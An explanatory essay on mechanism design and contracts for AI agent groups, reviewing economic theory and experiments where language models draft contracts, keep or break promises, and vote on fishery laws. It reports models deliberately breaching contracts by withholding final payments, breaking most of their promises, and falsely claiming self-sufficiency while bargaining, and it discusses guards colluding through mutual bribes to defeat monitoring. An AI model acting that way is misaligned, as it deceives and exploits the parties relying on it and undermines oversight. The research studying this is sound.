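The auction with equal shares is the only one of the three rules that isn't strategyproof, yet all three agents prefer it to the other two. An agent that rejected every rule with positive regret would talk the group out of its best option. But the result depends on shared beliefs. If B hears that A has an urgent job, B will bid higher and may win the block by mistake.

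Partners who divide all of their income among themselves also have weaker incentives to work. Their shares of each extra dollar add up to one dollar, so they can't each receive the full value of what their own effort adds. *The Firm as a Subeconomy*, by the economist Bengt Holmström, covers this problem, and *Holmstrom (1999)*, a page of notes on the paper, gives the algebra.

Suppose each of three agents can spend 2 on tuning the machine, which adds 3 to the group's income. An agent's own share of that is only 1, so none of them does it, although each would end with 1 if they all did. The notes describe a remedy called a budget breaker. The agents split the full income of 9 equally, but if income falls short, each agent's payment drops by the whole shortfall. If one agent skips the work, income is 6 and every agent is paid nothing. The agents are then supposed to destroy the 6 or give it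 to an outsider, but they would all rather split it. An agent that expects them to split it will skip the work, because its share would be 2, and it would end with only 1 by working.

### A contract that makes cooperation pay

Side payments can solve some problems of this kind without destroying anything. Suppose agents A and B share a disk, and either can cooperate by deleting its temporary files, which lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A and B could sign a contract under which an agent that defects alone pays the other t.

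| What they do | Payoffs to A and B, no contract | With the contract | With t = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Only A cooperates | 0, 3 | t, 3 − t | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Only B cooperates | 3, 0 | 3 − t, t | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − t by defecting. If B defects, A gets t by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is better in both cases when t is greater than 1, and the same holds for B. Once both have signed, they cooperate and neither pays the other.

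*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares ways to get language models to cooperate, uses a dilemma with the same payoffs. It states a general theorem that if every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, a suitable contract makes that outcome's payoffs achievable in equilibrium. It also notes that contracts can produce payoffs that no combination of actions in the original game would give.

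A drafter can use that freedom to benefit itself. A could write a contract that makes a lone defector pay 2 and B pay A 0.90 when both cooperate. Cooperating is still each player's best choice, whatever the other does. A ends with 2.90 and B with 1.10, and B has a reason to sign because it would get only 1 without a contract. If B checks only whether the contract makes cooperation worthwhile, it will miss that A has taken almost all of the gain.

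These contracts take effect only if both agents sign the same text. Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, studied what happens when each player instead makes its own binding promises before the game. They found that the outcome can be inefficient, even when players know everything about the game and promises cost nothing to make.

Separate promises barely work with the payoffs above. If the lone defector's payoff rises from 3 to 3.5, a joint contract still secures cooperation when t is above 1.5. But if A and B instead promise separately to pay each other 1.60 for defecting alone, B can do better by promising only 1.10. A's own promise still binds it, so if B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 1.90 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 1.10 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A therefore cooperates either way, while B defects and keeps 2.40. Together they get 3.5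 instead of 4.

A can't prevent this with a cleverer promise. B can cancel A's promise by promising to hand back anything B would receive under it, and then pay A just over 1 to cooperate while B defects. Each agent can secure almost 2.50 this way against any fixed promise by the other, but the two can get at most 4 between them, so no pair of separate promises can keep both cooperating. A joint contract avoids the problem because A's promise lapses if B changes its own. With the original payoff of 3, B would have no reason to try this because it would end up with slightly less than 2.

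Jackson and Wilkie's results are more favourable with three or more players. B can hand back a payment it receives from A, but it can't cancel one that A promises to C. The players can use such promises to support an efficient outcome in which everybody does at least as well as in an equilibrium of the original game. But the original equilibrium remains possible, so agents that can make these promises may still all defect. The analysis also assumes that players never run out of money and can't refuse a payment.

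### What a proposal gives away

A designer with no private information reveals nothing by choosing a rule. A participant who has private information can reveal it by proposing a rule, as Myerson (1983) explains in *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal*. To hide what it knows, the participant must propose the same rule whatever it knows, even though its knowledge may affect which rule it prefers.

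The earlier trading example shows the harm a careless proposal can do. A seller who values the object at 0 prefers the plan that makes trade most likely, while one who values it at 80 prefers an alternative. Under the first plan, a seller who reports a value of 0 sells at 50 to a buyer who reports 100. If the buyer reports 20, they trade at 20 with probability 5/6.

Suppose the seller can choose between the two plans. If it picks the first, the buyer can infer that the seller's value is 0. A buyer with a value of 100 then gains 50 by reporting honestly, but 5/6 × 80, or about 67, by claiming a value of 20. The buyer therefore lies, and the seller receives 16.67 instead of the 33.33 it expected. The seller would have done better to propose the second plan, as a seller with a value of 80 would, and collect 25. Myerson's theory of "inscrutable" selection concerns proposals of this kind, which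 the proposer can make no matter what it knows.

The dilemma matters less when the proposer can write any rule it likes. Mylovanov and Tröger, in *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal*, show that when participants' values are independent and money moves freely between them, a proposer with private information can still get the contract that would have been best for it before it learned that information. In the example, the seller can name a take-it-or-leave-it price of 99. The buyer's guess about the seller's value doesn't affect whether the buyer wants the object at 99, so the seller loses nothing by keeping its value secret. But the seller's power to write the rule still hurts the buyer. A buyer with a value of 100 keeps only 1, and a buyer with a value of 20 never gets the object, even from a seller who has no use for it.

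The problem is even harder with several proposers. Galperti (2012), in *Common Agency with Informed Principals*, shows that Myerson's argument for inscrutable proposals does not carry over when several informed parties compete to influence the same agent.

Agreeing on the rule early can remove much of this difficulty. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules* (Crawford, 1985) starts from the argument that bargaining should lead to an efficient mechanism if the participants can agree on it before they observe their private information. Before A, B and C know what the block of computing time is worth to them, each expects an average of 1.94 from the strategyproof auction with rebates and 1.67 from the free lottery, so all three would vote for the auction. Once B knows that its value is 7, it expects 2.25 from the auction and 2.33 from the lottery, so it votes against the auction.

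Hoffmann and Renes read the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem as a limit on votes on decision rules. If members already know their own preferences, an efficient rule may not win unanimous support over doing nothing.

### Rules that the group would replace

A group that adopts a rule may later vote against it. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (Holmstrom and Myerson, 1983) shows that a group may unanimously reject a rule even though no other incentive-compatible rule would make some members better off without hurting others. For example, suppose A and B have to decide how long to take a shared server offline while A installs an upgrade.

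| Agent and its private information | Short outage | Medium outage | Long outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, small upgrade | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A, large upgrade | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| B, sturdy job | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B, fragile job | 2 | 1 | −8 |

Each agent knows only its own situation and thinks the other's two situations are equally likely. They adopt a rule that makes the outage medium if B reports a fragile job. If B reports a sturdy job, the outage is short if A reports a small upgrade and long if A reports a large one. Neither agent gains by lying. For example, if A has a large upgrade, it averages 6.5 by being honest and 2 by calling the upgrade small.

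When the upgrade is small and the job is fragile, the medium outage suits neither A nor B. The rule includes this outage because B would otherwise call every job fragile. But when A has a small upgrade, it can suggest dropping the rule and taking a short outage. B agrees because it prefers a short outage whatever its job.

This ruins the rule for the other cases. If A always makes the suggestion when its upgrade is small, B can tell from A's silence that the upgrade is large. B with a sturdy job now expects a long outage if it says so, worth 0 to it, so it calls the job fragile and gets a medium outage, worth 1. The right to amend the rule by consent has therefore led B to misreport its job, and A with a large upgrade ends with 4 instead of an average of 6.5.

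Holmstrom and Myerson call a rule durable if it can withstand this kind of unanimous rejection, and they prove that efficient durable rules exist. An agent drafting a rule therefore has to consider which amendments the others would accept, and what they would learn from whether anyone proposed one.

Most groups need less than unanimity to change their rules. Barberà and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, study which voting rules would survive a vote held under the same rule. They describe a voting rule by the number of votes a proposal needs to replace the status quo. A rule is self-stable if no alternative rule would get enough votes to replace it.

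Suppose five agents vote on changes to a shared schedule. Three of them want a change to require two votes, the other two want it to require three, and all of them like a threshold less the further it is from their favourite. If the threshold is three, the three agents who want it lower have enough votes to reduce it to two. The other two then have enough votes to raise it back to three. All five would vote to lower a threshold of four or five, or to raise a threshold of one. No threshold is therefore self-stable, and Barberà and Jackson also find that this can happen in their model.

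The group can avoid this problem by setting a separate threshold for amendments. If ordinary changes need three votes and changes to the voting rules need four, the three agents who want a lower threshold can't get it. *Choosing How to Choose* proves that a self-stable constitution with two such thresholds always exists. But stability alone is a weak reason to recommend a rule, because a bad rule can last for years if amending it takes more votes than its opponents can collect.

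A stricter test is whether a voting rule would choose itself from a list of rules. *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions* calls a rule that fails this test inconsistent, because it "rejects itself according to its own rationale". Semih Koray, who introduced the idea in 2000, studied voting rules that treat all options alike and choose the option that every voter ranks first, if there is one. He proved that dictatorship is the only such rule that passes the test with every list. A group of agents that wants a fair voting rule therefore can't expect the rule to always choose itself.

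### Who enforces the rule?

All of these results assume that the agents keep to whatever they adopt. In the disk example, B could sign the contract, defect, and then refuse to pay the 1.50, but the payoff table doesn't include that outcome.

In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) distinguishes the legal game, which contains only the moves the rules permit, from the true game, which also contains the illegal ones. He argues that an equilibrium of the legal game is not self-enforcing because a player with no better legal move may have a better illegal one. Enforcement succeeds when the consequences of illegal moves make them less attractive than legal ones. For instance, if B saves 1.50 each time it refuses to pay and C catches half of all refusals, the fine for refusing has to exceed 3.

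C may also take bribes. Enforcing the contract against B moves 1.50 from B to A, so B would pay C up to 1.50 not to enforce it, and A would pay C up to 1.50 to enforce it. The group could appoint a fourth agent to watch C, but it would then need a fifth to watch the fourth. Hurwicz takes his title from the Roman poet Juvenal, whose question about who will guard the guards suggests that this regress never ends.

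Hurwicz thinks the chain of guards watching guards can end in several ways. Some guardians, whom he calls intervenors, are honest and have the power to discipline others. Voters can throw out officials who tolerate corruption. Ambition can also motivate officials to act against corruption. He describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a share further up, until higher judicial officials set up a sting operation that advanced their own careers. The guards can also form a circle, in which guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3.

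The circle is the most tempting of these for a small group of agents, since it needs no outsider. Hurwicz says it works if being watched is enough to make a guard truthful, but that is in doubt. Suppose the guards can make deals, and each one steals and pays its watcher to keep quiet. Guard 1 pays guard 2, guard 2 pays guard 3, and guard 3 pays guard 1. If the bribes are equal, they cancel out and each guard keeps what it stole, so the circle is no safer than a group with no watchers.

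Hurwicz's other answers rest on what he calls "casual empiricism". The sting worked because some officials stood to gain from it, and voters can remove a corrupt supervisor only if they find out about the corruption and care enough to act. He argues that Juvenal was wrong to think enforcement hopeless, and his examples are enough to support that. He does not say that self-interest always produces honest enforcement, and he gives Prohibition as a law that was never effectively enforced. His examples also do not show how a group of agents could find an intervenor among themselves.

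He gives less weight to physical devices, such as spikes that slash the tyres of cars leaving a car park by the wrong exit. Such devices may be more useful for software agents. A and B could each deposit 1.50 with a program that pays a lone defector's deposit to the other agent, leaving B no chance to refuse. The program would still need reliable information about who had cleared the disk, and whoever could alter the program or its records would be the new guardian.

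### What the rule-writer has to work out

An agent that helps to write a rule for itself needs to work out the following, and experiments with contracts and voting can test whether it does:

1. What each participant, itself included, will do under the rule, given what that participant wants and knows.
2. Where the payments go, and whether anyone can increase its share by changing its own report.
3. What each participant would get without the rule, and therefore which drafts it would sign.
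4. How the rule divides any gain it creates.
5. What happens if another participant changes its promise while the agent's own promise still binds it.
6. What a proposal reveals about its author, and whether the rule still works once the others know it.
7. Which replacement enough participants would later support, and how the prospect of that change affects what they do now.
8. What each participant could gain by breaking the rule outright, who would notice, and what that observer could gain by keeping quiet.

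## Contracts that agents write for themselves

A contract binds only the agents that sign it. An outvoted agent has to live under the law its group passed, but an agent that dislikes a contract can refuse it and keep what it would have had anyway. The right to refuse protects an agent only if it can work out what the terms will lead to.

Suppose A rents computing time from B for five weeks at a fixed weekly price. Their contract is complete if it specifies what each must do in every event that could affect the deal. It is incomplete if, for example, it omits what happens when B's machine breaks down. A contingency clause, which specifies what happens if a named event occurs, could fill that gap by letting A deduct the price of the lost hours from its next payment. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) also treat a contract as incomplete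 if events can make its terms impossible to satisfy, since the signers then have no guidance on how to act.

A contract can turn out badly for a signer in three ways. It may be drafted so poorly that someone loses even if everybody complies, another signer may break a sound contract, or another signer may keep to every term and still take advantage of them. Bad drafting and exploitable terms both test foresight, because a careful reader could spot them before signing. A breach doesn't show that the agent responsible lacked foresight, since it may have predicted the consequences perfectly, but its partner may have lacked foresight in signing without protection.

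### Hold-up and renegotiation

Protection matters most when one side has to spend something before the other does its part. Suppose A must spend 5 converting its data into a format that only B's machine can read. B then runs the job, which is worth 10 to A and costs B 2. If they agree on a price of 3, A gains 2 overall and B gains 1.

But once A has converted its data, B can refuse to run the job for less than 6. A would pay, because getting something worth 10 for 6 is better than getting nothing, but it would end up 1 worse off than if it had never started. If A expects this, it won't convert the data, and the deal never happens. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) compare it to paying a builder for a house that won't be ready for over a year, in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*.

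A binding price of 3 prevents hold-up but can cause trouble if circumstances change. If a fault raises B's cost from 2 to 12, A still gains 7 from the job but B loses 9. Each would be better off by 1 if B paid A 8 to cancel. Changing a signed contract by mutual consent is called renegotiation. It helps here, but it also gives B another way to hold A up, by inventing a fault that A can't check.

A and B could avoid this with a clause that lets B cancel at any time for a payment of 7. B would then cancel only if its cost rose above 10, which is exactly when the job isn't worth running. A would get 7 either way and wouldn't need to know B's costs. But the drafter has to foresee the fault to write this clause.

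### Drafting payments for four games

Tewolde and colleagues had agents draft the simplest kind of contract, which only attaches payments to actions. The agents played four games in which everybody does better if all cooperate, but someone is always tempted not to:

- a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the earlier disk example;
- a public goods game, in which three players each choose whether to put a point into a pot that grows by half before they share it equally;
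- the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5 and the cheaper one gains at the other's expense;
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They were prompted to maximise their own points.

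Each agent drafted a contract with one number for every action. A player who took an action marked +5 would collect 5 from the others, and a player who took one marked −5 would pay them 5. The agents then voted, approving as many drafts as they liked. The draft with the most approvals won, with ties broken at random, and it took effect if every player signed.

In a separate test, the agents instead drafted mediators, which are published plans for playing on behalf of anyone who delegates to them. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good mediator cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. If it cooperated in both cases, B could choose not to delegate, defect and collect 3.

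The table compares these results with three arrangements that needed no drafting. A score of 0 is the payoff when everyone defects, and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows results from a simulated population in which users gradually switch to the models that score best.

| Arrangement | Average score | After users switch models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
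| Changing partners, with their recent record visible | 0.32 | not tested |
| Changing partners, with their past partners' records too | 0.23 | not tested |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts came out ahead of mediators mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to a mediator that would have served them well.

Tewolde and colleagues also checked whether each draft would have made cooperation stable if adopted. In the public goods game, 94% of the contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting whatever the others did, and in the prisoner's dilemma 81% did. In the trust game, 83% of Claude's contracts worked, compared with 50 to 67% of the other models'. In 80 to 89% of the mediator drafts for the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, delegating was a best reply if the other player also delegated. The rate was about 22% lower in the other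 two games.

The trust game's payoffs may explain why the drafters had trouble with it. A contract changes behaviour through the gap between what it assigns to cooperating and to defecting. If cooperating is marked +3 and defecting −2, the gap is 5. A gap of 1 is enough in the prisoner's dilemma. In the trust game, the player who holds the investment gets 20 by keeping everything and 10 by sharing, so the gap has to be at least 10. The investor needs a gap of only 4. A drafter that sets the gap for the investor alone will therefore leave the other player better off keeping the money.

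Voting made up for some of the bad drafts. If two drafts each have a 60% chance of being sound, at least one is sound 84% of the time, though the voters still have to recognise it. At least one draft won everyone's approval 70 to 90% of the time, except for contracts in the trust game and mediators in the public goods game.

Nobody could break these contracts, because payments were automatic. The format also limited exploitation within the terms. Each number applied to every player, so if all the players took the same action, their payments cancelled out. No agent could therefore have written the lopsided contract from the disk example, in which B pays A 0.90 even though both cooperate.

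Even so, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, more than it would get from full cooperation, while Claude averaged 0.56. Those gaps can only come from games where the players chose different actions, so they reflect how the models played more than the contracts they drafted. Tewolde and colleagues say Claude was sometimes too nice in a population with occasional defectors.

The researchers also ran a stag hunt, a game in which mutual cooperation is already stable and the players only have to settle on it. There, letting players see their partners' recent record worked better than contracts, with averages of 4.96 and 4.33 out of 5. GPT-4o and Qwen scored lowest with contracts, possibly because the contracts were too complicated for them.

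The successful drafts are evidence of foresight, because a model had to predict what each player would do under payments that nobody had tried. But the agents knew every payoff, a draft contained only two to four numbers, and nothing could go wrong after signing.

### Promises on a board

CT-Bench is a board game built by Wyse and colleagues. Two players, Red and Blue, start in one corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. To enter a square, a player must give up a chip of that square's colour. Red has 14 red chips, Blue has 14 blue ones, and each has two green ones. A player who finishes gets 20 points plus 5 for every chip left, and a player who doesn't finish gets nothing. The players can promise to supply chips for each other's later moves but can refuse when the time comes, so a player who relies on such a promise can be held up.

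Before play begins, they can also negotiate a contract in one of three forms:

- **Squares, in code.** The contract lists the squares each player will pay for. A program transfers the chips, and a player who can't pay scores zero.
- **Squares, in natural language.** The transcript of the negotiation serves as the contract. At every move, a judge model reads it and decides whether the other player has to pay.
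- **Final points.** Each player promises up to 20 of its points to the other if it reaches the goal.

The researchers tested GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Llama 4 models and two Qwen3 models, all far weaker than the best models of December 2026. In the main experiment, each model played a copy of itself on 80 boards, with instructions to be selfish. On 40 of the boards, Red could finish alone but Blue needed at least one red chip. On another 20, each player needed two chips from the other, and on the remaining 20, neither needed help.

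| Contract | Share of the highest possible joint score | Both finished | Promises outside the contract broken | Both beat their solo score, where only Blue needs help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 60% | 32% | 0% |
| Squares, in code | 89% | 79% | 29% | 6% |
| Squares, in natural language | 75% | 57% | 33% | 9% |
| Final points | 78% | 62% | 30% | 10% |

The natural-language contracts did badly because the agents misjudged how much the contracts had settled. On the boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both kinds of square contract covered only about 1.3 squares per player, so the agents had to arrange the rest during play. With a contract in code, they proposed 3.0 further deals per game, and both players finished 79% of the time. With a contract in natural language, they proposed 1.4, and both finished 46% of the time, less often than the 61% without any contract.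 In 94% of refusals to trade under a natural-language contract, the agent said the contract made trading unnecessary, compared with 74% under code.

The judge doesn't seem to have been at fault. Wyse and colleagues found only 3 mistakes among 1,155 moves it had approved, although checking approved moves can't reveal any it wrongly refused.

When only Blue needed help, Red had the stronger position but rarely profited from it. Suppose Red can finish alone in the minimum six moves, and Blue needs one red chip. Without a deal, Red gets 70 and Blue gets nothing.

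| Deal | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 0 |
| Red pays for one of Blue's moves | 65 | 75 |
| Each pays for one of the other's moves | 70 | 70 |
| Red pays for one move, Blue for two | 75 | 65 |
| Red pays for one move, Blue gives 18 points | 83 | 57 |

Of the contracts written in code on these boards, 49% were even swaps. These swaps raised Blue's average score by 68% but made no significant difference to Red's, even though they look fair.

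Agents bargained harder over points. In one game between two copies of GPT-4.1, Red demanded 20 points for the single chip that Blue needed, and they settled on 18. Blue still did far better than with no deal, so this was hard bargaining and not exploitation. But a points contract only gave Red a reason to help Blue and didn't oblige it to, so the trade could still fail to happen. GPT-4.1 signed a points contract every time, yet both copies finished in only 46% of games, compared with 43% without a contract.

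Another negotiation between copies of GPT-4.1 shows both good drafting and exploitation. The players, Red and Blue, each needed the other's chips to finish. Red's first draft offered a red chip for a blue square. Blue caught the mistake by checking the draft square by square, then found that the next draft left out a square Blue would need. But Blue also falsely claimed that it could finish without Red. Red agreed, even though its prompt listed the chips Blue was missing, and promised to pay for a green square that Blue could have paid for itself.

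The rate of broken promises varied widely between models and had little to do with how contracts were drafted. When playing with a copy of itself, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1% of its promises, while Qwen3-30B broke 94%. Hold-up is also possible on some boards, where both squares next to the goal have the same colour and the player with chips of that colour can refuse to help once its own route is secure. Without a contract, such players broke 30% of their promises at those squares. A points contract, which gave them a stake in the partner's success, lowered this to 21%.

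Contracts enforced in code helped even the player that broke its promises. When Qwen3-30B moved first against GPT-4.1 on boards where each needed the other, it broke 96 of its 102 promises. Qwen averaged 51.5 points and GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2. With contracts in code, their averages rose to 65.2 and 48.5. Contracts made less difference in a version of the game where players swapped chips on the spot, raising the share of games in which both players finished from 65% to 71%. In the version where players relied on promises, contracts raised that share from 60% to 79%.

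### Planning for a bad week

Nothing on the board changes by chance. Sajja and colleagues introduced risk from chance events in a simulation called ContractSim, using the more recent models Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. A customer with $200 negotiates a contract with a caterer that covers six payment weeks alternating with five production weeks. The contract has to state the price of each dish, the deliveries in the production weeks and the payments in the payment weeks. Only the caterer knows how uncertain its supplies are.

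In the most uncertain settings, ingredient prices can double or triple, anywhere from half to all of an order arrives, and some of the stock spoils. A caterer that needs four tomatoes and orders four gets all four only a third of the time. To be certain of four, it has to order and pay for eight. It also has to succeed in every production week. If the weeks were independent, a 95% chance of fulfilling the whole contract would require a 99% chance of success in each week.

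The researchers count a contract as satisfiable if

P(all terms met | both sides' plans) ≥ 0.95

for the best plans that try to comply. They measure its value to each side by the average payoff when both comply as long as the other does. An agent's later breaches therefore don't affect the score of its contract.

The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. With little or no uncertainty, all nine pairings of customer and caterer produced contracts that left both sides better off than no deal. With high uncertainty, seven of the nine did so when the customer valued the meals highly, but only three did when it valued them less. Each pairing had only three attempts per setting, so these counts could easily change if the experiment were repeated. Across all settings, 15% of the contracts left someone worse off than no deal, and 23% fell short of the 95% threshold. The calculation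 assumes that both sides try to comply, so these failures come from how the contracts were drafted.

None of the agreed contracts contained a contingency clause. Such a clause could have let a caterer substitute one dish for another, make up a shortfall the following week or accept a lower payment for the shortfall. The researchers' calculations show that such clauses allow higher payoffs at the same reliability. When a prompt warned the agents about default and suggested contingency clauses, they added some, but these did little to make the contracts more complete or easier to satisfy. So the models could write contingency clauses when prompted but had trouble working out which ones they would need.

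The contracts still scored 94% for completeness, partly because the prompts required the agents to state every price, quantity and payment. Agents left to choose what to cover might omit more.

Sajja and colleagues also wrote a simple program that bargains without language and without the other side's private information. It starts with an ambitious target and lowers it according to

target = n + (a − n) × (1 − (t/100)^(1/5)).

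Here a is the program's initial target payoff, n is the payoff it would get without a deal, and t is the number of turns so far, out of 100. The target falls 40% of the way from a to n after one turn and 87% of the way after fifty. The program accepts any offer that meets its target and otherwise proposes a random variation on the last offer.

This program found mutually beneficial contracts even under high uncertainty, so private information alone can't explain the models' failures. The researchers conclude that it outperformed the models, but their comparison favours the program. They ran it with many values of n and plotted only its best reliable contracts, while they plotted the average of three contracts for each pair of models.

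### Keeping the last payment

To study breach separately from drafting, Sajja and colleagues gave the models 180 ready-made contracts. Each model's partner was a program that complied until the model broke the terms. The prompt told the models only to maximise their own payoff.

| Role | Model | Games in which it broke the contract | Average payoff | Payoff of a program that complies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
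| Customer | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | $366 | $344 |
| Caterer | Claude Opus 5 | 42% | $54 | $49 |
| Caterer | GPT-5.6 Sol | 29% | $55 | $49 |
| Caterer | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16% | $41 | $49 |

GPT-5.6 Sol usually made its payments until the caterer had delivered everything, then withheld the final payment. Skipping one payment out of six still gave it a compliance rate of 83%. The models broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones. According to a preliminary analysis of their reasoning, 94% of customers' breaches and 56% of caterers' were deliberate.

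In a single contract with no penalty, an agent that cares only about its payoff does best by keeping the last payment, so the customers' breaches aren't evidence of poor foresight. Whoever signs a contract that depends on that payment has failed to foresee the breach. Paying earlier doesn't solve the problem, because a caterer with all its money in advance can stop delivering. A deposit with a third party would protect both sides.

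The prospect of another contract can also make compliance pay. Suppose the caterer never again deals with a customer who has cheated. Sajja and colleagues show that complying is then the better choice if

δ ≥ (b − c)/(b − n).

Here δ is the weight the customer puts on the next contract, which can be read as the chance that there will be one. The customer gets b by breaking the contract, c by complying and n by making no deal. With b = $366 (GPT-5.6 Sol's result), c = $344 (the complying program's) and n = $200, δ only has to be about 0.13.

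Instructions also cut the breach rate, to between 3 and 13%. The researchers told the models either not to break the contract unilaterally, or that they were in a repeated game and might lose future contracts if they breached. With both instructions, customers' payoffs fell towards the complying program's payoff, while caterers' payoffs ended up well below it.

The caterers' losses may have come partly from the ban on renegotiation. In one game, Claude Opus 5 delivered reliably until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients, then decided that breaking the contract was cheaper. Suppose the remaining payments come to 12, the ingredients now cost 15, and the meals are worth 20 to the customer. A caterer that keeps delivering loses 3. If it stops, it avoids that loss, but the customer misses out on meals worth more than they cost to make. If they could renegotiate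 the price to 17, the caterer would gain 2 and the customer 3.

The simulation's rules allowed no messages after signing, so caterers couldn't propose a new price. Some may therefore have breached contracts that both sides would have preferred to renegotiate. But only the caterer sees the ingredient prices, so a caterer allowed to renegotiate could also invent a price rise to get more money from the customer. The experiment can't show whether the models would renegotiate honestly or make false claims.

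The models mostly protected themselves, but only after a partner had plainly cheated. When a customer never paid, GPT-5.6 Sol delivered nothing and lost nothing, while Claude Opus 5 took longer to stop delivering and lost about $20 on average.

### The case for optimism

Wyse and colleagues cite economists who speculate that agents could make tailored agreements cheap enough for people to strike many deals that aren't worth negotiating today. Some of the evidence supports this. Models nearly always reach an agreement, contracts in code help weak and strong models cooperate, and a sentence in the prompt prevents most breaches. Enforcement can also come from outside the agents, so they can cooperate even if they wouldn't keep promises on their own.

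Ordinary software may also partly fix poor drafting. To score the catering contracts, Sajja and colleagues used a program that works backwards from the last week to find the caterer's best order for every price and stock level. The program needs only the contract and facts the caterer already has. A caterer agent that can run code could therefore calculate its chance of meeting the terms and its expected profit before offering each draft. The customer couldn't do the same without knowing the caterer's supply risks, which the caterer may have reason to understate.

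## Laws that groups of agents write and vote on

Suppose A, B and C decide by majority how to share the block of computing time. B and C can pass a law that gives A the block and makes it pay each of them 4.40. The block is worth 9 to A, so A would keep only 0.20, while a free lottery would give it 3 on average. A would never sign a contract on those terms, but the law binds it anyway. Each agent in such a group therefore has to foresee how a law will affect it and how the others will vote.

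### A fishery with laws written in code

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, had five agents share a fishery for up to 12 rounds, in a simulation called GovSim-SelfGovern. The fish left in the lake after each round double, up to the lake's capacity:

next stock = min(capacity, 2 × (stock − total catch)).

Each agent needs 7 tons a round. An agent that catches less has to draw on its savings, and if these don't cover the gap, it starves and leaves the game for good. To support one agent, the lake has to hold the 7 tons that the agent catches and another 7 to replace them, so a stock of S tons can support S/14 agents indefinitely.

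The simulation has three levels of scarcity. In the abundant version, capacity stays at 100, enough for seven agents. In the tight version, it falls to 65, slightly too little for five, but the early surplus can make up the difference if the agents waste none of it. In the fatal version, it falls to 56, enough for exactly four. If five agents keep catching 35 tons, the stock then falls from 56 to 42, enough for three agents, and then to 14, enough for one.

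After fishing, the agents talk, and each may propose one law, written as a short Python function. A law can change catch limits, penalties, savings, the shared treasury and who belongs to the group. Before the vote, a program does a dry run of the law on a copy of the current situation to show its effects. Voters see a one-sentence summary and a list of those effects, but not the code. If a majority approves, the law runs automatically every round until the group amends or repeals it.

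Rehm tested two models each from Anthropic (Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5), OpenAI (GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano), Alibaba (Qwen 3.5 Flash and 122B) and Mistral (Small 4 and Large 3). None of them were among the strongest models of December 2026. One model played all five agents in each run. Each of the eight models played each version five times, which gave 40 runs for each version with laws and 40 runs without laws.

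The main measure is the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving. Agents that the group expelled by law don't count as starved, so a run can succeed with only one member left.

| Fishery | Nobody starved, without laws | Nobody starved, with laws | Anyone left at the end, without laws | Anyone left at the end, with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 52.5% | 75.0% | 72.5% | 85.0% |
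| Tight | 5.0% | 5.0% | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| Fatal | 0.0% | 2.5% | 20.0% | 25.0% |

Laws seem to have helped when there was enough for everyone, but the evidence is not firm. The increase from 52.5% to 75% is statistically significant on its own but not after correcting for the study's six comparisons. The change also varied by model. Haiku rose from no successes to four out of five, while Mistral Small 4 fell from three to one.

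Letting the models reason at length before proposing and voting raised success in the fatal version from 2.5% to 27.5%, and all eleven successes relied on expelling members. Starting the treasury with 100 units raised success by the same amount, but ten of those eleven successes kept all five agents by sharing out the money.

### Which laws passed

Across the three versions, groups without either of these advantages voted on 2,171 proposals and enacted 531.

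| What the law did | Share of proposals | Share of these that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Limited catches | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Supported members in need | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Expelled someone listed in the dry run | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Could expel someone later, but nobody in the dry run | 4.5% | 7.1% |
| Other | 2.5% | 18.5% |

Rehm concludes that agents can draft laws that would save the group but then vote them down. In the fatal version, 91 of the 118 laws whose dry runs listed at least one agent would have expelled two or more at once. Agents voted for such a law 6% of the time when it would expel them and 18% of the time when it would spare them.

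Voting is only part of the explanation. When Rehm let one agent enact laws alone, it passed all 32 expulsion laws it wrote, yet only 15% of those runs succeeded. Timing may matter as much as voting. All seven runs in which the first expulsion came in rounds 0 to 2 succeeded, compared with one of the six in which it came in round 6 or later. This fits the lake's arithmetic, though groups that were already doing well may have passed laws sooner.

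### What the dry run missed

The program rejects a draft that crashes, takes too long or tries to change something it is not allowed to, such as the stock of fish. It also rejects a draft that creates or destroys resources, sets a catch limit so low that an agent must starve, overdraws the treasury, or expels everyone. The agent that wrote the draft sees the error and has two chances to fix it. Rehm does not report how many drafts failed these checks, so we can't tell how often the models anticipated them.

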